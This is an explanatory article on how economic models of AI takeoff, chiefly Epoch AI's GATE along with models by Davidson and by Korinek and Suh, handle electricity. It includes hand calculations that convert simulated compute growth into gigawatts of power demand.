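# How economic models of AI takeoff, such as Epoch's GATE, represent energy

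## What GATE simulates, and why electricity could matter to it

GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, simulates how AI could change the world economy. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, released it in March 2025 with an interactive version that lets anyone change the assumptions and see the results. GATE is a takeoff model, which means it links growing AI inputs to the automation of work and then to economic growth. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from a minor influence on the economy to a dominant one. Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues (2025), in *GATE*, also call it an integrated assessment model. In climate economics, where the term comes from, such a model joins a technical process (warming) and an economy in one system, so that each affects the other. In GATE the technical process is the development of AI.

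GATE tracks computation and money but has no variable for electricity, which computers also need. How much this omission matters depends on how the model works and how much power the simulated computing would draw.

### The loop

The simulation starts in 2025 with world output at $110 trillion a year. Each year the simulated economy divides its output among consumption, ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, AI chips (with the factories and data centres they require), and research into better hardware and software.

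Money spent on chips adds to the compute stock, the computation that all installed AI hardware can perform in a year. It is measured in FLOP per year, where a FLOP is one floating point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Hardware efficiency, written H in the equations, is the FLOP per year that one dollar of hardware buys. Erdil and colleagues start H at 10¹⁸, based on the speed and price of Nvidia's H100, a common chip for training AI systems. Hardware research then raises H towards a physical maximum. Hardware fails or goes out of date at a rate of 30% a year, and expanding the stock quickly adds an extra expense, called an adjustment cost.

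Software research produces better algorithms, which get the same result from fewer operations. GATE counts this as more computing by multiplying the compute stock by software efficiency, set at 1 in 2025, to get effective compute. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the paper, praised an asymmetry in the model that he considers very real in the industry. A better chip design improves only hardware bought from then on, while a better algorithm gets more out of every chip already installed, without using more electricity.

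Effective compute has two uses, training and inference. Training is the long computation in which an AI system learns from data. It costs a large sum once, and the owner can then copy the resulting parameters at will. Inference is running the trained system, which costs money every time. More training lets AI do more kinds of task, and more inference lets more copies work at once. Within limits, inference can also substitute for training, because a system that runs for longer on a problem can solve harder ones. In GATE's default settings, a hundredfold increase in inference can replace a tenfold increase in training.

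GATE ties the share of tasks AI can do to the size of the largest training run. It treats all work in the economy as a range of tasks, from the easiest to automate to the hardest. AI can do 10% of them at the start, and the share stays there until the largest training run, with an allowance for extra inference, reaches about 3 × 10³⁰ effective FLOP. Each further order of magnitude (a factor of ten) adds roughly 15 percentage points, until the share reaches 100% at about 3 × 10³⁶, the training requirement. The largest run at the start of the simulation is 5 × 10²⁵, nearly eleven orders of magnitude short. Full automation means that AI can perform every economically useful task, whether or not it yet does so.

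The central value for the training requirement comes from a 2020 estimate by Ajeya Cotra, based on biological comparisons such as the computation of the human brain. Users can set it anywhere from 10³³ to 10⁴¹. Epoch AI's online documentation lists it among the few parameters that matter most, so the dates in any GATE run depend on a number that is uncertain by several orders of magnitude.

In GATE, all compute not used for training goes to running digital workers. A digital worker is the amount of AI needed to do as much of a task as one human worker. By default, running one takes 10¹⁵ effective FLOP a year on the easiest task and 10²⁴ on the hardest, a billion times more. Erdil and colleagues set the upper figure by raising an estimate of the human brain's computation by one or two orders of magnitude, because they consider the brain unusually efficient.

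### From digital workers to output

Digital and human workers then enter a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output:

Y = A × (labour composite)^(1−α−μ) × K^α × F^μ

Y is world output, A is a constant productivity term, and K is ordinary capital. The labour composite combines the work that humans and digital workers do across all tasks. (The paper uses T for two unrelated quantities, the labour composite and the training requirement.) F is a fixed factor, an input such as land that nobody can accumulate. The exponents set how strongly output responds to each input. With the default α of 0.35, quadrupling the capital stock raises output by about 62%. The default μ is 0, so the fixed factor has no effect on output unless a user changes μ.

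GATE's labour composite combines tasks using an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another. When the elasticity is below 1, the scarce input limits how much the others can add. GATE's default parameter ρ is −0.65, which corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.61, so tasks are complements. For example, a hospital with unlimited paperwork capacity but no additional nurses treats only a few more patients. The value is rough because Erdil and colleagues interpolated it from a survey of studies on a related question, how well capital replaces labour, rather than how well one task replaces another.

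The strength of this limit can be calculated from the formula without running the model. Suppose AI can do a share f of all tasks, there are enough digital workers that those tasks never hold back output, and every human moves to the remaining tasks (GATE lets workers move freely between tasks by default). The labour composite can then reach at most (1 − f)^(1/ρ − 1) times what humans alone would supply. With ρ at −0.65, that is about 2.5 times at 30% automation, 5.8 times at 50%, 21 times at 70% and 345 times at 90%. The unautomated tasks do hold back output, but the limit they impose rises quickly, long before full automation. At full automation the limit disappears, and the economy can build more labour just as it builds more machinery.

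Higher output leaves more to invest in chips and research, and that investment raises output further. Ryan Greenblatt, another reviewer, thought GATE was better than earlier takeoff models at modelling how the money earned from automation funds more chip factories.

In GATE, one hypothetical decision-maker, called a social planner, chooses how to divide output and how to split compute between training and inference. The planner maximises the well-being that a typical household gets from its consumption over time, discounting the future at 5% a year, and in the default version knows in advance how automation will unfold. Erdil and colleagues chose this approach to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how AI markets work, but they acknowledge that it leaves GATE without prices, wages or interest rates. This is a gap for electricity, because the model cannot show its price rising when data centres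 compete for a scarce supply.

### What the default settings produce

GATE's planner invests far more in AI than anyone does in reality. Epoch AI's announcement of the model, *GATE* (2025), reports that in the default run AI immediately receives 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, and describes this result as unrealistic. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) puts the optimal figure for 2025 at $25 trillion, while Erdil and colleagues estimate actual spending on compute at about $200 billion a year. Potlogea and Ho, who both worked on GATE, explain that workers worldwide earn around $50 trillion a year, so enabling AI to do their work sooner would justify enormous spending. They admit they cannot fully explain why investors do not behave this way. Firms may capture only part of the benefit, or doubt that it will come.

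In GATE's default run, automating 30% of tasks can raise the growth of world output above 20% a year, compared with a recent average of about 3%. Explosive growth, defined as more than 30% a year, requires automating roughly 50 to 70% of tasks. Growth in the default run already reaches 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call "far too aggressive to be plausible".

GATE has three optional additions meant to slow growth. They let research benefit people other than those who pay for it, make investors unsure how far automation can go, and stop workers from moving to new tasks. With all three switched on, growth is still 12% a year, about the peak of the East Asian booms, when 40% of tasks are automated, and it still becomes explosive around full automation. Potlogea and Ho conclude that rapid growth is a more robust result than they had expected. That is fair for incentives and labour markets,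 but none of the additions restricts the physical supply of anything, so the test doesn't show whether a power shortage would slow growth.

In Empiricrafting's *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the hosts of a podcast on the economics of technology reacted to GATE's 23% figure with open disbelief. Cunningham (2025) lists forecasts of AI's effect on growth, including +30% from GATE, +0.29% from authors at the European Central Bank, and 0.25 to 0.6% from authors at the OECD. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) still gives a range from 0.1% to 30% of additional growth a year. Some of these figures concern productivity or a single country, while GATE's concerns world output, but those differences cannot explain a 300-fold range.

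Epoch AI describes GATE's outputs as conditional on the model's assumptions, not as forecasts. It considers them useful for the broad pattern of automation but much less reliable as numbers. Epoch also warns in the documentation that the solution method, which searches numerically for the best plan step by step, can go wrong for some parameter values, and that the model is likely to perform poorly near and after full automation. Any conclusions about electricity drawn from GATE have the same limits and are best read in orders of magnitude.

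### From computing to watts

A joule is a unit of energy, and a watt is a rate of energy use equal to one joule per second. A device that draws 1,000 watts for an hour uses 3.6 million joules, or one kilowatt-hour, the unit on household bills. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, which Erdil and colleagues take as today's price, a dollar buys 36 million joules. Large power supplies are measured in gigawatts (billions of watts) and terawatts (trillions).

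The link between computing and power is energy efficiency, the FLOP that hardware performs per joule of electricity. It is a different quantity from GATE's H, which counts FLOP per dollar, and a chip can become cheaper without becoming more frugal. One conversion gives the power that any compute stock draws when it runs all year:

power (watts) = compute stock (FLOP per year) ÷ (energy efficiency (FLOP per joule) × seconds in a year)

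Erdil and colleagues cite an estimate from 2023 that all the AI hardware in the world could perform at most 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP a year. Assuming a round figure of 10¹² FLOP per joule for AI chips of GATE's starting year, and about 31.5 million seconds in a year, that hardware would draw a little under 10 gigawatts. The calculation uses the compute stock rather than effective compute because software gains need no extra power.

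The same conversion shows why electricity could matter to a model with so many digital workers. If AI supplied every task with as many digital workers as there are humans doing it today, there would be 3.6 billion in all. On GATE's default runtime figures, with 2025 software, they would need about 1.7 × 10³² FLOP a year, which would draw 5.5 terawatts. Humanity's entire energy use averages about 16 terawatts, based on the 5 × 10²⁰ joules a year that Erdil and colleagues cite. Such a workforce would run on better technology than 2025's, though. Software ten times better and chips ten times more energy-efficient would cut the power needed to 55 gigawatts, and GATE's defaults allow software alone to improve ten-thousandfold. But an economy growing at 30% a year would soon need many more than 3.6 billion digital workers.

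Power can enter this loop as a cost. Paying for electricity along with chips and buildings makes effective compute somewhat more expensive, which slows the loop. Servers account for 60% of the total cost of owning a one-gigawatt AI data centre, according to a May 2026 entry by Amelia Michael and Ben Cottier in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and electricity shares the remaining 40% with everything else. A higher electricity price would matter little to a planner willing to spend $25 trillion in a year.

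A power ceiling, an upper limit on the electric power available to AI computing, would limit the compute stock that can run to the ceiling multiplied by energy efficiency and by the seconds in a year. Any chips the planner bought beyond that limit would stand idle, and effective compute could grow only through better software and more energy-efficient hardware. GATE includes a distant limit of this kind, based on the heat that the Earth can shed, but none based on the power stations and grid connections that exist in a given year. In their conclusion, Erdil and colleagues list electricity provision among the constraints that their adjustment costs do not fully capture and that could change both the timing and the extent of AI's spread.

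Whether power is a separate limit on the loop or only one cost among others depends on how fast money can add electricity supply. If power stations can be built as quickly as chips, supply never limits the loop. If they take years longer, the planner spends trillions on hardware that cannot run.

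## How fast GATE lets computing grow, and the electricity that would take

The adjustment cost on expanding the compute stock is GATE's closest equivalent to a slow-growing power grid. Solving its formula by hand shows how much growth it allows and roughly how much electricity that growth would use.

### The price of growing quickly

A firm that buys a few chips pays their ordinary price. A world that tries to double its whole stock within a year pays far more, because chip factories are already busy and new ones are slow to build. *GATE* represents this with one equation:

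I = (Q ÷ (χ × a × H)) × [(1 + a × H × J ÷ Q)^χ − 1]

Q is the compute stock and H is hardware efficiency. J is what the new hardware would cost at ordinary prices, and I is what the economy pays for it. Both appear as I in the paper, with different subscripts. The exponent χ, 4 by default, sets how steeply the cost rises with speed. The timescale a, 2 years by default, sets how soon the cost starts to rise.

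H × J is the computing added in a year, so H × J ÷ Q is that addition as a share of the existing stock. Call this share g. To find g for a given amount of spending, multiply both sides by χ × a × H ÷ Q, add 1, take the χ-th root, subtract 1 and divide by a:

g = [(1 + χ × a × H × I ÷ Q)^(1/χ) − 1] ÷ a

This is the gross addition. After the 30% yearly loss of old hardware, called depreciation, the stock itself grows by g − 0.3.

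Suppose the planner spends $20 trillion in the first year, roughly the amount that goes to AI in GATE's default run, and the existing stock of computing is 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP per year. At ordinary prices, that money would buy 2 × 10³¹ FLOP per year, or 67 times the stock. Multiplying 67 by 8 (χ times a) and adding 1 gives about 534, whose fourth root is 4.81. Subtracting 1 and halving gives 1.90. The planner therefore adds 190% of the stock in a year, and after depreciation the stock grows by 160%. That added hardware would cost $571 billion at ordinary prices, so adjustment costs absorb 97% of the $20 trillion.

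Slower expansion is much cheaper. Adding 5% of the stock in a year costs $1.16 per dollar's worth of hardware. Adding 30%, which only replaces what has worn out, costs $2.31, adding 100% costs $10, and adding 200% costs $39. Because of the fourth root, spending sixteen times as much at the top of this range would only slightly more than double the rate of addition.

The GATE paper gives an example with a gentler adjustment cost, using an exponent of 2 and a timescale of one year. It states that investing 100% of the stock's value in a year loses around 70% of the money to adjustment costs. The paper's own formula gives a loss of about 27%, so the example probably swaps the share lost with the share that gets through. Readers who rely on the example will overestimate the adjustment cost at those settings.

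Epoch AI based the two-year timescale on how long chip factories take to build. The paper cites John VerWey's 2021 study of 635 factory projects between 1990 and 2020, in which the average time from the start of construction to production was 1.6 to 2.2 years, depending on the region. There is less evidence for the exponent of 4. Epoch AI uses an exponent of 2 for ordinary capital and judged that chips, which need specialised machines and materials, should be considerably harder to scale up. Golub called some of GATE's assumptions about adjustment costs controversial and asked for the reasoning behind the formula, but added that modelling of this kind has to start somewhere.

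Neither number comes from data on power stations, transmission lines or grid connections. GATE would presumably count a power station as ordinary capital, which has a milder adjustment cost and a timescale of only one year. No equation links the amount of ordinary capital to the amount of computing that can run.

Users can set the exponent between 3 and 5 and the timescale between one and four years. Changing one at a time, with the same $20 trillion and starting stock, gives first-year gross additions between 118% and 319%. GATE's growth in computing is therefore uncertain by a factor of nearly three in the first year, before accounting for electricity.

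### Five years at $20 trillion a year

The table below applies the formula year by year. It is a hand calculation, not a run of GATE, whose planner would change its spending every year. It rests on these assumptions:

- Spending on compute stays at $20 trillion a year. This is somewhat generous, because GATE's figure for AI investment also includes research.
- The stock starts at 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP per year, the estimate of all the world's AI hardware that Epoch AI cites.
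- Hardware efficiency starts at 10¹⁸ FLOP per year per dollar and rises 27.5% a year, GATE's starting rate.
- A new chip performs 10¹² FLOP per joule in 2025. Each later year's chips are 40% more energy-efficient, which is the recent rate of improvement according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, a collection of its research on the subject.
- Chips keep the energy efficiency they had when new, run all year, and stop drawing power when they retire. Retirements fall evenly on chips of all ages.
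- The chips account for 40% of a data centre's power. Epoch AI gives this share for GPUs, the type of chip that does most AI computing. The rest goes to other equipment and to cooling.

| Start of year | Compute stock (10²⁹ FLOP per year) | Gross addition during the year | Power for chips (GW) | Power for whole data centres (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 3.0 | 190% | 10 | 24 |
| 2026 | 7.8 | 151% | 25 | 62 |
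| 2027 | 17 | 125% | 44 | 110 |
| 2028 | 34 | 108% | 66 | 165 |
| 2029 | 60 | 95% | 88 | 220 |
| 2030 | 99 | – | 109 | 270 |

In five years the computing stock grows 33-fold and the power it draws grows about 11-fold. GATE's heat limit is about twenty million times higher than the stock in the last row, so it doesn't affect these results. By the end, whole data centres draw 270 gigawatts, about 1.7% of humanity's present energy use.

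Growth slows each year even though spending doesn't fall, because the same $20 trillion is added to a larger stock of computing and cheaper hardware only partly offsets this. In 2029 the stock grows by 65% after depreciation, compared with 160% in 2025.

The gigawatt figures are probably accurate only to within a factor of two or three, because they depend on the round figure for the energy efficiency of 2025 chips. The 11-fold growth doesn't depend on that figure, but it does depend on how energy efficiency improves and on which chips benefit. Only new chips benefit, because an old chip keeps using as much electricity as it did when it was new. If every installed chip became 40% more efficient each year, the chips would draw 58 gigawatts in 2030 instead of 109.

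The result also depends on the length of the time step. GATE's equations describe continuous change, but its software advances one year at a time by default, as does the table. If the stock instead grows continuously, hardware added in January already supports further growth in June, so the stock ends up 49 times as large as at the start and power grows about 15-fold. This difference comes from the arithmetic rather than from anything about AI, but it changes the result by half.

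When it announced *GATE*, Epoch AI suggested that investment in computing alone may exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times the level at the time. Cutting the table's budget nearly in half, to $11 trillion a year (10% of output), takes away only about a third of the growth, and the stock is still multiplied by 22.

More hardware research could instead increase the power draw. In the table, H improves at a constant 27.5% a year, but GATE's planner can spend more on research, and ten times as much spending would raise the rate to about 38%. Cheaper chips would then enlarge the stock, which would draw more power unless energy efficiency also improved faster.

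### Which stock does GATE start from?

GATE may not use the starting value of 3 × 10²⁹. The paper cites that figure and another estimate of about 10²⁹, then reduces them to 10²⁸ because not all of the hardware can be used for AI. Epoch AI's documentation for the interactive version lists 10²⁸ FLOP per year as the "initial runtime compute", with an allowed range from 10²⁷ to 10²⁹, but gives no separate starting value for the total compute stock, Q. Runtime is one of the two uses of that stock, and the largest training run at the start is tiny by comparison, so the software probably starts with a stock close to 10²⁸.

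The adjustment-cost formula offers some support for the lower figure. With a stock of 3 × 10²⁹, the formula implies that the real spending of about $200 billion a year would add 29% to the stock before depreciation. Depreciation is slightly higher than that, so the stock would shrink. With a stock of 10²⁸, the same spending would roughly double the stock in a year.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a background paper to a scenario of very rapid AI progress, projects that global AI compute will grow by a factor of 2.25 a year through December 2027. Under GATE's formula, growth at that pace would cost $10.6 trillion a year from a stock of 3 × 10²⁹, and about $350 billion a year from a stock of 10²⁸. Only the second figure is near what companies were spending when Epoch AI built the model.

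As a count of hardware, though, 10²⁸ FLOP per year is much too low. That much computing would need about 0.3 gigawatts for the chips, or 0.8 gigawatts for whole data centres. Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme, already had 0.3 gigawatts running at a single site in Abilene by April 2026. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips designed for Google, had reached the equivalent of 2 million Nvidia H100s in one quarter. That quarter's shipments add up to about 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP per year, six times GATE's lower starting stock.

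The two starting points give very different multiples but fairly similar end points:

| | Start at 3 × 10²⁹ | Start at 10²⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| Compute stock after five years (FLOP per year) | 9.9 × 10³⁰ | 3.9 × 10³⁰ |
| Growth of the stock | 33-fold | 390-fold |
| Power for whole data centres, 2025 | 24 GW | 0.8 GW |
| Power for whole data centres, 2030 | 270 GW | 97 GW |

A 30-fold difference between stocks in 2025 shrinks to 2.5-fold by 2030 because, in the formula, the cost of expansion depends on the size of the addition relative to the existing stock. The same $20 trillion is much larger relative to a small stock, so the small stock partly catches up.

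The higher start is the better guide to electricity use because it is closer to the hardware that exists. The lower start is probably closer to what a user of GATE sees. Converting GATE's default output directly into watts would therefore understate the power needed in the first few years and show a more than hundredfold increase, mostly because it starts too low.

### Real power and real money

According to Epoch AI, the world's AI data centres had a total power capacity of about 30 gigawatts in the last quarter of 2025, comparable to New York State's peak demand. That falls between the table's 62 gigawatts for the start of 2026 and the roughly 5 gigawatts on the path from the lower starting point. The comparison is not exact, because Epoch AI's figure is for capacity, while the table's is for power draw and assumes that every chip runs all the time.

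In the real build-out, Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and Stargate alone is projected to exceed 9 gigawatts by 2029. These figures don't give a world total, but the trend in computing allows a rough estimate. If computing grows 2.25-fold a year and energy efficiency improves by 40% a year, power demand grows by about 61% a year. Starting from 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, that gives 77 gigawatts at the end of 2027 and 200 gigawatts at the end of 2029. The 2029 figure extends the growth rate two years beyond the period that AI 2027 covers and should not be read as a forecast.

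Under the table's assumptions, GATE's planner reaches 165 and 270 gigawatts at about the same dates, so the gap in electricity narrows from about double to about a third. This is surprising because the planner spends around 100 times as much as real firms did when the simulation starts.

This happens because GATE's formula yields little computing per dollar when growth is fast. Real firms have grown their computing faster, per dollar, than the formula would allow from a realistic starting stock. Stargate's $500 billion for a little over 9 gigawatts, for example, comes to about $55 billion per gigawatt. At that price, $20 trillion would build around 360 gigawatts in a single year. For the same money, GATE's formula delivers 45 gigawatts of new data centres, before retirements, in the table's first year. Nobody could build 360 gigawatts of data centres in a year, and the adjustment cost is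 meant to reflect that, but the comparison shows how much of the planner's budget goes to adjustment costs.

It also means GATE's investment figures are a bad guide to its electricity demand. Potlogea and Ho put the optimal share of world output for AI in 2025 at 24%. With GATE's optional additions for research and investor uncertainty, the share is still around 15%, or about $16.5 trillion. The research addition alone barely changes the 2025 share. In GATE, 100 times the investment would take far less than 100 times the power, because most of the extra money never becomes hardware.

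Even so, the simulated economy would have to add about 50 gigawatts of data-centre power a year, more than the world's AI capacity at the end of 2025. Whether power companies could keep up is disputed. Anson Ho and three colleagues argued in Epoch AI's newsletter in December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck for AI in America than most people think. They were discussing the real build-out, which is large but slower than the simulated one.

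### Why an adjustment cost cannot imitate a power limit

Making the adjustment cost in GATE steeper is the wrong way to represent scarce electricity, because it penalises how fast the stock grows, not how large it is. *GATE* suggests severe adjustment costs as a way to test supply bottlenecks, which makes sense for chip factories.

In the formula, growth depends only on H × I ÷ Q, the computing that the money would buy at ordinary prices relative to the existing stock. The growth rate is therefore unchanged if the stock and the spending are both a thousand times larger. Doubling the stock in a year costs $10 per dollar of hardware whether AI draws 10 gigawatts or 10 terawatts, which is more than half of all the energy humanity uses today. The formula doesn't account for the expansion at 10 terawatts needing a thousand times as many power stations.

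If spending (I) and hardware efficiency (H) stay fixed, the computing stock (Q) eventually stops growing at about 1.44 × H × I, where gross additions equal the 30% lost to depreciation. Doubling spending doubles that level, whereas a power ceiling would not rise if the planner spent more on chips.

The formula also responds to the wrong kind of technical progress. If engineers halve the price of a chip without changing its speed or electricity use, H doubles and the planner can afford faster growth under the adjustment cost, but a data centre at the limit of its power supply can't run any more chips. If they instead halve the chip's electricity use and leave its price unchanged, the same power supply can run twice as many chips, but the adjustment cost doesn't change because it contains H and not energy efficiency.

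Harsher settings don't solve this. With the timescale raised to four years, the longest GATE allows, the stock in the table would still grow 13-fold by 2030. With the exponent also raised to 5, it would grow about sixfold. A user could perhaps choose values for the two settings that match an expected power path for a few years, but only for one level of spending and one rate of hardware progress. The match would also fail over time, because slower growth only delays the point at which power use passes any given number of gigawatts.

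The restriction also eases over time, whereas a shortage of electricity would more likely tighten. In the table, the planner pays $35 for each dollar's worth of hardware in 2025, when whole data centres draw 24 gigawatts. By 2029 they draw 220 gigawatts, but the price has fallen to about $9 because the stock is growing more slowly in percentage terms. If electricity were the constraint, the first few gigawatts could come from spare capacity on existing grids, but later ones would need new power stations, so the cost of expansion would rise as the stock grew.

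## How other takeoff models handle energy

GATE is not unusual in having no separate variable for electricity. Takeoff models can treat energy in three ways, and the choice determines how a power shortage could affect their results. Energy is explicit when it has its own variable, such as the watts available to AI or the price of a kilowatt-hour. It is folded into cost when the model tracks only money, and electricity is one of the things that spending on computing pays for. It is absent when computing or automation grows at an assumed rate, regardless of spending or construction. GATE mostly folds energy into cost, apart from its distant heat limit.

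One relation shows what a model needs before it can say anything about electricity:

growth of power demand ≈ growth of spending on chips + growth of FLOP per dollar − growth of FLOP per joule

Some takeoff models track spending and FLOP per dollar. None of the economic models below tracks FLOP per joule, so readers have to convert their results into watts by hand, as with GATE.

### Davidson: electricity inside the price of computing

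Tom Davidson built the best-known takeoff model before GATE, and Epoch AI helped him program it. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) asked how long it would take to go from AI that can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can automate all of them. GATE uses his "FLOP gap", the increase in effective compute needed to go from modest to full automation. His best guess for the gap is four orders of magnitude, and he considers anything from one to eight plausible.

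Three quantities close the gap:

effective compute in the largest training run = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on FLOP

Electricity can enter Davidson's model only through the number of FLOP a dollar buys or the amount people spend. Davidson guesses that world spending on AI computing will double about every three years once investors "wake up" to its value. He bases this guess on recent chip-industry revenue, how long it takes to build a chip factory, and the growth of munitions production in wartime, none of which concerns the power supply.

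FLOP per dollar also doubles about every three years at first, so the computing bought each year grows by about 59% a year. If energy efficiency improves by 40% a year, the recent rate, the power drawn by each year's new chips grows by only about 13% a year. Davidson's simplest calculation, which ignores AI's own contribution to research, takes eight years to cross the gap, and at these starting rates power demand would be 2.7 times as large by the end. AI 2027's projection of computing growth implies a much faster increase in power, 61% a year, and Davidson's 2023 guess about spending looks low by comparison.

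His full simulation, the Full Takeoff Model, adds the work that AI does, which shortens the crossing in his best-guess case from about 12 years to 5. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives one production function for goods and services, another for hardware research and a third for software research. Each combines capital, labour, effective compute, the level of automation and a general productivity term, and none includes energy as an input.

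Power stations would presumably count as capital in this model. Davidson assumes that a fixed fraction of tasks can be done only by machines and equipment, not by people or AI. His "wild guess" is that unlimited AI with no additional capital would raise world output about sixfold. The full *Takeoff speeds report*, which his summary condenses, gives about fourfold. But capital does not limit how many chips can run. If the simulated world had too few power stations, its factories would produce less while its AI chips ran at full speed.

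A limit on total power would affect Davidson's fastest simulated takeoffs less than those that depend on years of buying new hardware. He ran the model many times with different assumptions, and in the fastest tenth of runs AI goes from automating 20% of tasks to automating all of them in less than ten months, too little time to build many power stations. But he attributes most of these takeoffs to a small FLOP gap combined with developers moving a larger share of existing chips into one training run. Those chips already have power, although moving the work to one place might strain the local grid.

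### When a price can stand in for a power supply

The *Takeoff speeds report* bases the cost of running AI, as opposed to training it, on the market price of renting chips, which covers electricity along with the owner's other costs. In 2023 a customer could rent an A100, an older Nvidia chip, for about $1 an hour. An A100 performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, and a standard estimate for the human brain is 10¹⁵, so running the equivalent of a brain costs about $10 an hour.

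An A100 draws up to about 400 watts, which costs 4 cents an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If chips account for 40% of a data centre's power, the full bill is nearer 10 cents. Electricity is therefore 4% to 10% of the $1 hourly rental price. If electricity doubled in price, the rental would rise to between $1.04 and $1.10, and two to five months of hardware progress at Davidson's initial pace would offset the increase. An error of that size hardly matters in a model whose FLOP gap is uncertain by seven orders of magnitude. This is a good argument for folding energy into cost as long as electricity is cheap relative to chips and anyone who pays for it can get it.

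Electricity stays cheap relative to chips only if FLOP per joule keeps up with FLOP per dollar. GATE starts with FLOP per dollar improving by 27.5% a year. FLOP per joule is improving faster, at 40% a year, so electricity's share of the rental price should shrink. Under Davidson's model, the share could grow instead. He estimates that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research produces about five doublings of FLOP per dollar. If cumulative spending grew by 17% a year, FLOP per dollar would double about every ten months. If FLOP per joule kept improving at 40% a year, electricity would go from 4–10% of the rental price to half of it in four to six years. A gap that wide probably wouldn't last, because smaller transistors tend to improve both measures. Still, a model that tracks only dollars would not show the change.

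The more serious problem is the quantity of energy. The *Takeoff speeds report* suggests the year in which the world can run ten billion AGIs (artificial general intelligences, here meaning AIs that can do virtually all cognitive tasks) as a marker for when AI's collective abilities clearly exceed humanity's. At ten A100s each, and 1 kilowatt per chip including the rest of the data centre, they would draw 100 terawatts, about six times all the energy humanity uses. The price of $10 an hour doesn't reflect this, because electricity is 10% of the cost whether one AGI is running or ten billion.

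A small cost share also makes the shortage worse, because a higher price does little to discourage buyers. Suppose AI at $10 an hour, including $1 of electricity, replaces a worker who costs $30 an hour. The price of electricity could rise 21-fold, to $2.10 per kilowatt-hour, before the worker became cheaper. If supply could not expand, employers would keep bidding the price up and still use every available watt. A fixed figure for FLOP per dollar leaves out this price increase. In a footnote to the report, Davidson warns that heavy demand for chips could push the cost of running AI back up. He concludes that the supply of chips will be the main limit on how many AIs can run, and he does not mention the supply of power.

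Leaving out power is fairly harmless for the takeoff dates Davidson thought most likely, but it is a large omission when someone uses the same model to study a takeoff in the 2020s. The median date for AGI in his simulations is 2043. If energy efficiency improved by 40% a year from 2023, the same ten billion AGIs would need about 120 gigawatts in 2043, four times the capacity of the world's AI data centres at the end of 2025. In 2028 they would need more than 18 terawatts, which is still above humanity's total energy use. Better software would reduce both figures.

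### Korinek and Suh: automation that advances by assumption

Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, economists at the University of Virginia, were mainly interested in wages. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide all work into small tasks and rank them by complexity, which they prefer to measure as the computing a machine needs to do the task. An automation index, I, marks the most complex task that machines can do:

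output of task i = capital + labour, if i is below I; labour alone, if i is at or above I

Energy is absent from the part of the model that drives automation. The index grows exponentially at a fixed rate g, and this growth requires no spending, so neither a higher electricity price nor a lack of power stations can slow it.

If the hardest human task has a finite complexity, I_max, full automation arrives after ln(I_max ÷ I₀) ÷ g years, where I₀ is the starting value of the index and g is its annual growth rate. Korinek and Suh set these values so that full automation takes 20 years in one scenario and 5 in another, which makes the date an input. A power shortage could enter the model only if the modeller chose a lower g. Halving g would turn 20 years into 40.

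Korinek and Suh justify exponential growth by pointing to Moore's law, under which chip performance doubles about every two years, and to the computing used to train leading AI systems, which had been doubling about every six months. These trends have different implications for electricity. Moore's law amounts to growth of 41% a year, almost exactly the recent rate of improvement in energy efficiency, so an index that followed it would need no more power each year. Training computation that doubles every six months grows fourfold a year. After efficiency gains, its power use would grow about 2.9-fold a year, or 190-fold over the five years of the faster scenario. The equations are the same in both cases, so the difference appears only when they are converted into watts.

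Korinek and Suh also simulate a "business-as-usual" scenario, similar to a model that the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones published in 2019. Machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year. Output grows by about 2% a year, and its long-run growth rate is proportional to the speed of automation. If scarce electricity halved that speed, growth would fall to about 1%, but the modeller would have to enter the slower speed as an assumption.

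Energy comes closest to being explicit in the extension on fixed factors. Korinek and Suh count anything people can produce more of as capital, and they name power plants along with computing, robots and factories. Land, minerals and solar radiation are in fixed supply. They add a fixed input M to the production function:

Y = A × (task composite)^α × M^(1−α)

M works in nearly the same way as GATE's fixed factor F, with 1 − α in the role of GATE's μ. Without M, full automation leads to steady growth of 18% a year, but with M, growth eventually stops. Capital accumulates until its return falls to 14% a year, the sum of the discount rate and depreciation, when adding more brings no gain. In a business-as-usual simulation that gives M a 10% share of output, wages peak after about ten years. After about 25 years they fall to the return on capital, so a worker earns no more than a machine doing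 the same job.

M does not represent a shortage of power stations. Korinek and Suh's formula for the final capital stock, rearranged, shows how far away the limit can be:

capital + labour = M × [αA ÷ (discount rate + depreciation)]^(1 ÷ (1 − α))

The final stock is proportional to the fixed factor M, so a hundred times more M allows a hundred times more machines and workers. If M stands for sunlight, it is abundant, since humanity's present energy use is about 0.01% of the solar energy reaching the Earth. In this model, an electricity shortage in a given year caused by unfinished power plants or transmission lines is a shortage of capital, not of M. Korinek and Suh let capital grow as fast as people save, with no construction delays, and list adjustment costs among the additions for future work.

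M also has no influence on the automation index, so AI would continue to learn new tasks on schedule even as a severe energy shortage reduced the simulated economy's output. Because the formula multiplies M by everything else, scarcity slows growth but never caps output. Doubling machines and workers together, with M unchanged, still raises output by 87%.

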